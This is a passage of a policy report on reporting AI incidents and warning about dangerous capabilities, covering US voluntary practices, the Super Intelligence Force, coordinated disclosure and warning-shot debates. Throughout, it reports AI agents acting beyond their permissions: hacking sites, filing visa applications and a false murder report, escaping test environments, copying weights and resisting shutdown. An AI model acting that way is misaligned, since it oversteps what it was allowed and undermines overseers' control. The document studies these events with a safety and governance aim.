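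Under the ninth practice, the developer would first make any report the law requires, including cybersecurity reports to CISA. It would then voluntarily report the control incident to the NSA's AI security centre and to CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards centre. The practice also covers near misses. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a list of compromised machines would not explain the agent's behaviour. The tenth practice is to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

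This arrangement has some of what supporters of voluntary reporting want. CAISI and the NSA do not regulate AI companies and cannot fine them, so a developer has less to fear from either agency than from the FTC. US aviation has a similar separation, in which NASA runs the confidential reporting system and the FAA regulates.

The practices offer much less on legal protection. National Law Review notes that they do not address legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. The publication expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, and suggests that companies run their incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is sensible advice for a company that might get sued, but it means that voluntary guidance could produce the same cautious, lawyer-drafted accounts that its supporters expect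 from a legal duty.

The Mitiga executive complains in TechRadar that the practices are meant for companies that train or evaluate agents, although none of the outside organisations affected in 2026 was doing either at the time. The eighth practice, that developers should notify victims, partly addresses his complaint. But a victim that relies on this notice won't learn of the incident until the developer has noticed it.

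NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations using AI to adopt the practices, but they are not binding, and companies that adopt them may still describe incidents in different ways. Participants at a NIST workshop in May asked for common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also pointed out that an AI system may respond differently when investigators repeat the same conditions, which makes the original records more important.

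NIST's later report on the workshop, summarised by the trade publication MeriTalk, sets out a plan without deadlines. NIST will update its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. A possible second part, more relevant to control incidents, would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that could cause harm. NIST also plans to set up a group where organisations can exchange lessons, and to study what technical evidence and context an incident report should contain. One difficulty is that the prompts and tool records investigators need may contain private or commercially sensitive information.

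### The White House's course

The Trump administration began with information sharing. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about security threats across critical industries. The plan also called for existing incident-response procedures to cover AI, as Raunak and Cihon reminded the NIST workshop in *AI Incident Management* (2026).

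In July 2026 the White House said it would formally bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, examined one such initiative, Gold Eagle, which the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense departments run together. Gold Eagle relies on companies to volunteer information about newly discovered vulnerabilities and how their models behave. FDD warned that companies would hesitate if sharing exposed them to lawsuits or antitrust trouble, and argued that the initiative's success depended on a legal framework to protect them.

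On 29 September, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal risk controls and outside audits. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had circulated the draft, according to a Semafor report that ASPI cites. Trump rejected new federal rules and called the accord "morally binding".

Days later Trump created a group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that the group's work includes reviewing how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents. The group is also supposed to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response using agencies' existing powers.

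The Force soon took a harder line. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the Force's leaders declared that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models without delay and quickly repair the damage. They called this a national security duty, said it was not optional, and warned that they would not tolerate late reports. But the statement set no penalties and did not explain how anyone would enforce it, as Axios pointed out in an account relayed by TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. Companies that did not comply therefore risked little except the administration's displeasure, though that may still matter a good deal to those that want government contracts.

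The Force formally adopted its charter the following week (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 17 October, Clayton said a central priority was to work out how AI companies report incidents and how government and industry then respond. He wanted the process to be timely and comprehensive, and the Force was considering making it mandatory. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he also asked for "candid and comprehensive" conversations between companies and government.

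Clayton may find it hard to get both. In the same interview he said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. That seems fair, but a company whose agent has just hacked a website will think about that before being candid. The Force's leaders also include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, whose agency is investigating the developers. A developer that shares information with the Force has no obvious assurance that the FTC will not use it.

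### Who would get the November relief

The Force met again on 12 November and discussed incentives. Emil Michael, its vice chair and the Defense Department's technology chief, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The Force also considered legal relief, but accounts of the meeting differ on who would benefit.

Trump's AI task force asked agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Bloomberg cited an unnamed official as saying the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. A Reuters report based on the administration's statement, published as CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, describes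 options for getting critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

The Force's own words fit the Reuters account better. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* quotes the Force as referring to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". The Force urged regulators not to take enforcement action against victims of attacks in which AI had overwhelmed their defences. An AI developer could presumably qualify if hackers used AI to break into its systems, but a developer whose agent broke into somebody else's would not. The unnamed official may have been describing a wider plan, but the Force did not promise one in the quoted words.

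By mid-November the Force had told developers to report immediately but had named no penalty for failing to report, and it had offered relief only to companies that the developers' AI agents might attack. This relief would not remove all of a victim's legal risk, because it depends on federal agencies choosing not to act against the victim and would not by itself stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing.

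Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that Reuters reported no decisions or timetable from the meeting. The administration also left unclear whether reporting would be voluntary and how the relief would relate to the 2015 law, due to expire in December, that protects companies that share information about cyber threats.

### Hearing only what members choose to tell

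The obvious objection to all these schemes is that members of a voluntary channel share only what they choose to. Reuters, reporting on the November meeting, noted that AI companies had often disclosed incidents involving their agents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. According to Infobae, the technology news site The Next Web thinks the industry is unlikely to volunteer bad news.

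Supporters can fairly reply that these companies had no safe harbour, so the late disclosures do not show how they would behave with one. But a safe harbour deals only with legal risk, and a company that fears losing customers or hearing rivals gloat more than it fears lawsuits will still keep quiet. Confidential sharing helps with customers, but sharing through the Forum means telling rivals.

Australian ministers, by contrast, began planning mandatory reporting after OpenAI was late to notify the government of unauthorised access to official systems. Under the planned national standards, developers would report incidents with rogue agents to the affected organisation and to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. ASPI reports that the government hoped to introduce the legislation by the end of 2026.

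The Frontier Model Forum wants near misses kept mostly in voluntary channels but accepts that grave incidents belong under formal reporting. This concedes much of the objection to voluntary sharing, since companies have most reason to hide the worst cases. The Forum also wants the companies subject to reporting rules to help define what counts as reportable. These companies know which definitions would work in practice, but they would also benefit from a high threshold, because it would let them choose whether to report any incident that fell below it.

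Companies will also share less voluntarily if they fear that doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. In New York, for example, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred can start the 72-hour reporting deadline, so a frank message to a sharing group could later serve as evidence of what the developer knew. But exempting anything shared in the group from the duty to report would let a company avoid reporting a serious incident by sharing it there.

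One solution is to prevent confidential messages from being used as evidence against their author while keeping the duty to report the underlying event. A company would then gain no legal advantage by staying silent in the group, and speaking there would not excuse it from reporting to the state. The October practices similarly put legally required reports before voluntary sharing, but federal guidance cannot grant the protection, which would have to come from Congress or the state legislatures.

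## The case for warning about capabilities before any harm

Most of the reports discussed so far describe something that an AI system has already done. A test can reveal what a model could do before anyone has used it to cause harm. Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model can break into the networks that control power stations. Nobody has attacked anything, so there is no incident to report. But electricity companies would want to know, since other developers may soon train models with the same ability and take less care over who can use them.

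In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) urged Congress to set up a system for warning about AI capabilities before they cause harm. They consider incident reports valuable, but a report that follows an attack comes too late to prevent it, while a warning about a capability might help defenders prevent an attack if it gives them enough time.

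Suppose a developer discovers a new hacking ability in a test, and attackers will have something similar 12 months later. Defenders need nine months to prepare: one to check the result, two to search important software for flaws, two to write repairs and four to get operators to install them. If the developer reports the ability at once, defenders finish three months before attackers get it. If the developer waits four months, they finish a month after. If nobody warns them before the first attack, they are exposed for at least nine months.

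The real interval may be short. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on AI and hacking. CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected that the kind of advanced hacking abilities AI companies were withholding or restricting would be broadly available within the year. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote. This was a forecast, and the agencies cited no secret intelligence for it. If they were right, defenders had time to repair much software but probably not to replace the old equipment in every water plant.

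### One finding, from test to countermeasure

The memo to Congress is a short version of *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal that drew on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. A dual-use capability here means a high level of skill that poses a serious risk to security or public safety, such as skill at helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control. Some of these skills are also useful for defence.

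The proposal borrows from a practice in cybersecurity. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, and the maker repairs the flaw before the researcher publishes it. For AI, the "finders" would be whoever discovers a dangerous capability, such as a developer's own staff, hired testers, government evaluators or independent researchers. They would report it to a "coordinator", preferably a government office, which would sort the reports and send the important ones to "defenders". Defenders are those who can act to reduce the danger, including government agencies, other AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make DNA to order.

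In the proposal's main example, a developer tests a model partway through training and learns that it has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer reports this to the coordinator, which passes it to CISA, the lead agency for cyber threats. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and tells the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security to prevent the model's theft and restricts what users will be able to do with it.

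The government and the developer then use the model to look for flaws in several industries, and the operators patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a model with similar capabilities and attacks American infrastructure, but the attack has little effect.

This story ends well only if the developer happens to run the right test, reports the result promptly and lends out its model, and if a year is long enough. The defenders' model also has to find most of the flaws that the attackers' model would find, although two models with similar overall skill might find different ones. Hacking is still an unusually good case for early warning, because a model that can find flaws for attackers to exploit can also find them for defenders to repair.

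Biological threats are harder to defend against. A model that helps design a dangerous virus might also help design a vaccine, but a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch. Defenders could use the time a warning gives them to improve the screening of DNA orders, for instance by looking for dangerous sequences that do not closely resemble a known pathogen. The proposal's second example is an improved open-source tool for biological design. Nobody can restrict access to a tool that is already public, so the government in the example can only follow progress and develop countermeasures gradually.

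The experts identified several ways the process could fail. Many independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which could lead companies to report too much to avoid penalties, or too little because they doubted that a safe harbour would cover the report. Tests also differ between companies, and an evaluation built for one company's model may not work on another's. A coordinator could therefore receive two alarming results and be unable to tell which model was more dangerous.

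Finders also face legal risks. A tester who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets may have broken the laws on handling classified information. Proving that a model can design an illegal drug might require making the drug. An ordinary safe harbour against lawsuits would not solve these problems, because the finder needs permission before running the test.

### What rivals would and would not learn

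Companies might agree to share their results confidentially with a government office but still object to sharing them with competitors. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) try to solve this by separating information about dangers from information about how a company builds its models. Several of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind while writing the paper, so the scheme partly reflects a developer's view of what it could share.

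| What the developer discloses | Government | Other developers and independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods, data, computing power, current and planned uses | Yes | No |
| Test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards, including cases in which they failed | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a company finds that its model can write a new kind of malicious software. Under this scheme, rivals would learn what the model did and how the company tested it, so that they could run similar tests, but not the model's design or training data. The government would receive all of this information, though the company could restrict the most dangerous details to particular agencies.

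Only developers that contribute information would receive any from the others. This reciprocity rule gives companies a reason to join, but a careless company that refuses may be the one that most needs the warning. Kolt and colleagues don't say that the government should withhold urgent warnings from such a company, and doing so would be strange when the aim is to protect the public.

They also suggest removing companies' names from reports that go to rivals and outside experts, but not from those that go to officials. This would protect reputations, although a knowledgeable reader could sometimes guess the company from the tests it ran. To make a voluntary promise more credible, each company could pay a deposit when it joined and get it back in stages as long as it participated in good faith.

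The line between dangers and trade secrets is not always clear. A technique for making a model follow instructions reliably is a safeguard, but it also makes the product better. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and don't offer a precise rule for separating the two. Even the bare fact that a model can do something can be commercially valuable, because rivals who learn of it know that the goal is achievable.

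Compulsory reporting raises a more serious problem. Kolt and colleagues point out that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. A company cannot report a capability it never looked for. This is less of a problem for incident reports, since an attack can come to light without the developer's help. So a duty to report capabilities probably needs either a duty to test for them or evaluators who can run the tests themselves.

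### Who would receive the warnings

California's summaries of internal risk assessments and the Frontier Model Forum's exchanges cover some capabilities, and Moran's bill would go further. But none of these arrangements makes a government office responsible for receiving a warning and finding the people who can act on it.

Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted to put such an office in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and was then receiving reports under President Biden's 2023 order. They noted that BIS would need a mandate and resources to coordinate a response, and had neither. They also foresaw that a later administration might cancel the reporting rules, as Trump did in 2025.

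Their other candidates had different strengths. The AI Safety Institute, a forerunner of CAISI, was not a regulator. CISA already shared cyber threat information with industry and other agencies. The Energy Department had national laboratories that could test models in classified facilities, but its technology office was much smaller. If no government office took on the role, a non-profit research organisation could, perhaps with an antitrust exemption.

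Congress would name an agency to lead the response to each kind of danger, so the coordinator would not be expected to fix anything itself. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency, for instance, would handle AI that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council. In 2024 it was unclear who would take charge if a model became good at deceiving people or acting by itself, because no agency's work covered these abilities. The federal practices of October 2026 partly filled this gap by asking developers to report control incidents to the NSA and CAISSI, but those reports cover only what an agent has already done or nearly done.

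*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also recommends funding government evaluators to run tests directly, audit company tests or otherwise take part in them. Evaluators who see a result themselves do not have to wait for the company to decide it is worth reporting. They would still need enough independence to disagree with the company, and the proposal notes that there was no clear way to settle disputes between hired testers and developers over how serious a finding was.

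If companies had no legal duty to share information, the government could sign agreements with individual companies setting out how it would use what they shared. These agreements could promise confidentiality and rule out using the information in antitrust cases. They would be quicker to arrange than a law, but a company could refuse to sign.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

No system like this existed in late 2026, but AI companies gave the US government a similar warning. They had found previously unknown weaknesses in encryption, the mathematical scrambling that keeps messages, bank logins and stored files secret. The companies told officials privately, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The public learned on 2 December that the findings existed.

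In a joint statement that day, NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. The agencies assessed, in consultation with the companies, that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat", but they still wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA published separate guidance for the operators and suppliers of classified and military networks. The guidance told them to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, and to find and remove several methods not approved for government use, including some that commonly protect websites. Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that experts expect to be hard even for quantum computers.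 Quantum computers powerful enough to break today's encryption do not yet exist. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA told operators to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix straight away.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then backed the government's advice. Their statement urged organisations to adopt the federal post-quantum standards "as soon as possible", according to a Cloudflare post on X quoted in TechRadar's *'We're not doomed'*. The statement did not describe the discoveries either.

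The agencies did not disclose which companies had made the discoveries, which systems were affected or what the weaknesses were. Anthropic had published a theoretical attack two days earlier, but a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. Anthropic's work was also awkward because it described how a quantum computer might attack post-quantum encryption, which the agencies were telling everyone to adopt. The company said in a disclaimer, quoted in Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*, that its results had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

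This secrecy made the warning hard to interpret. One article's headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, claimed far more than the agencies had said. Some people also thought AI had produced a breakthrough in quantum computing, which TechRadar calls a misconception. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on encryption, called a warning like this from the NSA "quite rare".

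"Immediately accelerate" can be consistent with no "immediate and widespread threat" when a repair takes years. In June the White House had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Spies can also collect encrypted data now and wait until they can read it. The NSA believes adversaries are already doing this.

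Suppose an agency sends a file in 2034 that must stay secret until 2049, and it uses the old encryption because its deadline for replacing it is 2035. A spy copies the encrypted file. If someone learns to break that encryption in 2040, the spy can read the file nine years too early, even though the agency met its deadline. This is an unusually strong argument for warning before harm, because an incident report in 2040 would come too late to re-encrypt the spy's copy.

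The episode also gives the voluntary approach some support, because the companies told the government about a danger before any known attack, and officials gave operators specific things to do. But disclosing a discovery about encryption makes a company's model look brilliant, so it is easier than disclosing a near miss that makes the company look careless. Willingness to report a discovery is therefore weak evidence that companies would volunteer their failures.

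It is too early to know whether the warning will reduce harm. The public does not know when the companies made their discoveries or how long they waited before telling officials. The agencies also relied partly on those companies for their assessment. That was probably unavoidable, since the companies understood the findings best, but independent cryptographers could not check the assessment.

### What a warning gives away

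A warning can also help attackers. If the NSA announces that AI has found weaknesses in encryption, a hostile government learns that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. It may then assign more mathematicians and computers to the search. A report that a model can design a new virus also tells attackers what is possible, and defenders may have no quick remedy.

According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, defenders can get ahead of attackers if the attackers either do not know that a capability is available or do not have access to a system that has it. A public warning tells attackers that the capability is available, so the defenders' lead then depends on keeping such systems out of attackers' hands. For dangers from a model acting by itself, the developer must also be able to keep the model under control.

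Restricting access to a model protects against some capabilities more than others. An attacker who hears that a model is good at hacking still has to steal it, get an account or build something similar. But if a model finds a method for breaking encryption, someone may be able to write the method down and use it without the model, so restricting access would not help if the method leaked. CBS News raises the possibility that thieves could steal such methods from AI companies, which is a good reason to limit how many people receive the details and to start repairs early.

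In December the agencies published the advice and kept the method secret. Another invented example shows why this can be better than staying silent. Suppose that with only private warnings, operators would take 30 months to replace their encryption, because many of them would not hear about the problem or would not treat it as urgent. Attackers would discover the weakness in 24 months, leaving operators exposed for six months. A public warning would alert attackers that a weakness existed, and they would find it in 18 months, but operators would finish in 15, three months before the attackers succeeded. If the government also published the method, attackers could start using it immediately and operators would be exposed for the full 15 months.

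A private warning is sometimes better than a public one. If only five companies use the affected software, officials can call all five and don't need to alert anyone else. For a biological danger with no countermeasure, a public announcement might greatly help attackers while giving ordinary people nothing useful to do. It could still make sense to warn DNA suppliers and vaccine researchers privately.

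An independent researcher who finds a dangerous capability and has no trusted place to report it may post it online. Giving more outside researchers access to models would uncover more dangers, but it would also increase the number of people who could make them public. A secure reporting office would reduce that risk, provided that it answered researchers and could protect what they sent.

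## The case that reporting is premature, or comes too late

Some critics think it is too early to make AI companies report incidents, because the rules cost money now and the technology may soon make them obsolete. Others think reports will come too late, because the worst AI disaster might leave nobody able to learn from it. The first group would mostly leave developers alone until there is better evidence, while the second would restrict development before then.

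### The cost of starting too early

Business groups argued against early rules while California was debating SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill (2025) quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. The groups pointed out that a developer might not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected to sending the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, because criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries.

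OpenAI warned lawmakers that they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation" (Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). CEQA, California's 1970 environmental review law, looked like a simple requirement but led to years of court battles over building projects. A small reporting duty could grow in the same way. But opponents of a building can use CEQA to delay it, whereas SB 53 lets a developer release a model without anyone's approval.

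Definitions can also become outdated. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) consider a system that sorts incidents by the technology involved. If the system predated the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". Revising the categories would fix this but make it harder to compare one year with the next. Researchers also haven't settled whether a recurring failure, such as the same faulty agent deleting files at 400 companies, counts as one incident or 400.

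Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). With liability, legislators don't have to list every dangerous event in advance. But the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and leave nobody liable. Victims also have to find out who harmed them before they can sue, and incident reports could help with that.

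Critics offer much less evidence about what reporting would cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that blocking state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure the cost of incident reporting. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that backed SB 53, acknowledged that incident reporting would cost the state some money but argued that avoiding a catastrophe would be worth far more. This argument is also inconclusive, because it assumes that the reports would help to avoid one.

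*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a narrower complaint from CCIA's head, Matt Schruers. He says that companies operating nationwide face different rules and definitions in different states, and that this is hardest on small businesses. But few small businesses train models large enough to fall under SB 53, and a single federal reporting rule would solve the problem without abolishing reporting.

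### Short first reports and better sorting

Most of these objections, including the danger of too many trivial reports, are reasons to design a reporting duty carefully. Suppose a government office can examine 500 reports a year. With a narrow threshold, it receives 100 reports and finds all eight that point to a serious danger. With a broad threshold, it receives 5,000, of which 40 point to a serious danger. If the staff choose 500 at random, they will find about four of the 40. If a standard form helps them choose which reports to examine, they might find 30. A broad threshold can therefore be much better or much worse than a narrow one, depending on how well the office sorts the reports.

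Asking for brief notices of most events and full accounts of only the worst also keeps costs down. Suppose a brief notice costs a developer $5,000 and a full account costs $300,000, and the developer has 100 reportable events a year. Full accounts of all of them would cost $30 million. Brief notices of all 100, with full accounts of only the worst five, would cost $2 million. Deadlines can vary with severity too. Sidhu and colleagues set out the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which allow two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for other serious incidents.

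California has already adopted some of these ideas. SB 53 allows the first report to be brief and amended later, which addresses much of the objection that early reports are made without all the facts. The law also restricts access to the summaries of internal risks to officials who need to see them. This reduces the risk of theft but does not remove it, so the state would still be wise not to collect working details of an attack unless it needs them. From 2027, the state's technology department will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which could become outdated just as quickly.

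It is harder to deal with companies that find fewer incidents because they search for them less. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If the same were true of AI agents, a company that ignored complaints from its staff and customers could miss more than a third of its incidents and appear safer. A duty to monitor agents and keep logs would help, but most critics of early rules want developers to have fewer duties.

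Critics who want to wait for evidence also have to explain where it will come from. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements of SB 1047, a tougher predecessor of SB 53, "premature" in a letter asking Governor Newsom to veto the bill. He did veto it, partly because he thought it lacked a basis in empirical analysis of AI systems. SB 53 is meant to supply that kind of evidence, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says it can do so without halting AI development. That is a good reply to critics who call reporting premature, but SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, which makes compliance cheaper, also means the law will produce evidence more slowly.

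### No fire alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. In follow-up experiments, students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) with this research. He thinks people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

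Yudkowsky argues that there will be signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, but that people will always be able to dispute them. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that a machine could play chess without much general ability. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, which later mastered the board game Go, was better evidence of general progress, but he did not claim to know whether it meant AGI was ten years away.

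The people building a technology can misjudge it too. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw one three years later. Yudkowsky concludes that people who wait for an unmistakable sign will still be waiting when AGI arrives.

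He also doubts that institutions that ignore early signs will handle later ones well. If a country is careless enough to protect its bank accounts with nine-digit numbers, he argues, it will not fix the problem after a hundred million of those numbers leak. He calls this the law of continued failure. It is too strong as a general rule, since the FAA did eventually provide for altitude restrictions, though only after seven years of warnings and the crash of Flight 514.

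Yudkowsky was writing about signs that AGI is near, but a reporting threshold is an attempt to build the kind of alarm he thinks is missing. If a law required an emergency review whenever a model was caught copying its own weights to an outside computer, officials could begin one without worrying about seeming foolish. One reader of the essay added that people react to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so governments might need drills as well as thresholds.

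Yudkowsky expects that whenever someone proposes an alarm for AGI, someone else will soon propose a completely different one. He is probably right, but a legal threshold needs only enough votes to pass, and SB 53 became law without every expert agreeing on its definitions. It is harder to choose a threshold that a dangerous model would cross while people could still stop it.

### Would a smaller disaster help?

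In AI safety, a "warning shot" is a public failure of AI control that is alarming but survivable. Early arguments about AI risk often assumed that no warning shot would come before a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this assumption as weaker than it once looked, because AI abilities have developed unevenly and perhaps more gradually than expected. It also argues that almost nobody is preparing for ambiguous warnings.

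Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that such warnings would be enough. Soares, posting as So8res (2022), had already reached that conclusion in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the two argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. A survivable disaster would therefore probably come from a less capable system, and people could draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might claim that they had to move faster to build defences.

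They also doubt that governments respond well to shocks. After COVID, governments did not ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though experts had not settled whether the virus came from a laboratory. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to. These examples suggest that a disaster may change little, or may mainly help people who already have a plan. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* similarly argues that an event works as a warning only if people already understand what it would mean. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that a severe pandemic could leave governments too busy to regulate AI while development continued, and that people might not learn that AI had helped to cause it.

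Near misses could make people complacent. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how, before an accident, organisations ignore problems because nothing terrible happened the previous times. If an office published 50 reports of agents escaping their test environments and no one came to harm, readers might conclude that escapes were normal. Near-miss reports therefore need to explain how much worse the outcome could easily have been.

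Yudkowsky and Soares's most serious objection to learning from incidents is that developers often do not understand the causes. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaky cooling line. Six of the seven Apollo missions later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer tends to retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. This limits the value of incident reports, but a report can be useful without a full explanation. If an agent escapes through a badly configured server, other developers can fix their own servers even if nobody knows why the agent tried to leave, though they will be less prepared for an agent that finds another way out.

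People can accept all the benefits of reporting and still want limits on AI development. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an irreversible AI disaster is 5% a year. The chance of getting through 20 years without one is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If reports of smaller incidents lead to fixes that halve the annual risk after the second year, that chance rises to 0.95² × 0.975¹⁸, or about 57%. This is a large improvement, but it still leaves about a 43% chance of disaster. If the annual risk were 0.05% instead, the chance of avoiding disaster would be about 99% even without those fixes, and a halt to development would be much harder to justify. So the disagreement is largely about how big the risk is and how much the smaller incidents have in common with the disaster.

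Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the world should halt frontier AI development without waiting for a clearer warning. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots* cites an earlier version of this proposal, Yudkowsky's call to shut down all the large computer clusters used to train AI, but also recommends that governments prepare to act decisively if a warning comes.

### The response in 2026

The incidents involving AI agents in the summer of 2026 were an early test of these predictions. In August OpenAI announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after another incident, it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses show that a company will sometimes slow down after a warning well short of catastrophe. But OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards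 were good enough. In November Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new flagship models.

The federal government responded with a voluntary accord and no new statute. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Keith notes that there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI at the start of December. States also faced federal pressure. In February the White House had called a Utah bill that would have required incident reports within 15 days "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*).

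The incidents may have had more effect on what politicians were willing to propose. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include getting into secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down. Officials would need to learn that a model had done these things, so even a ban would depend partly on reports.

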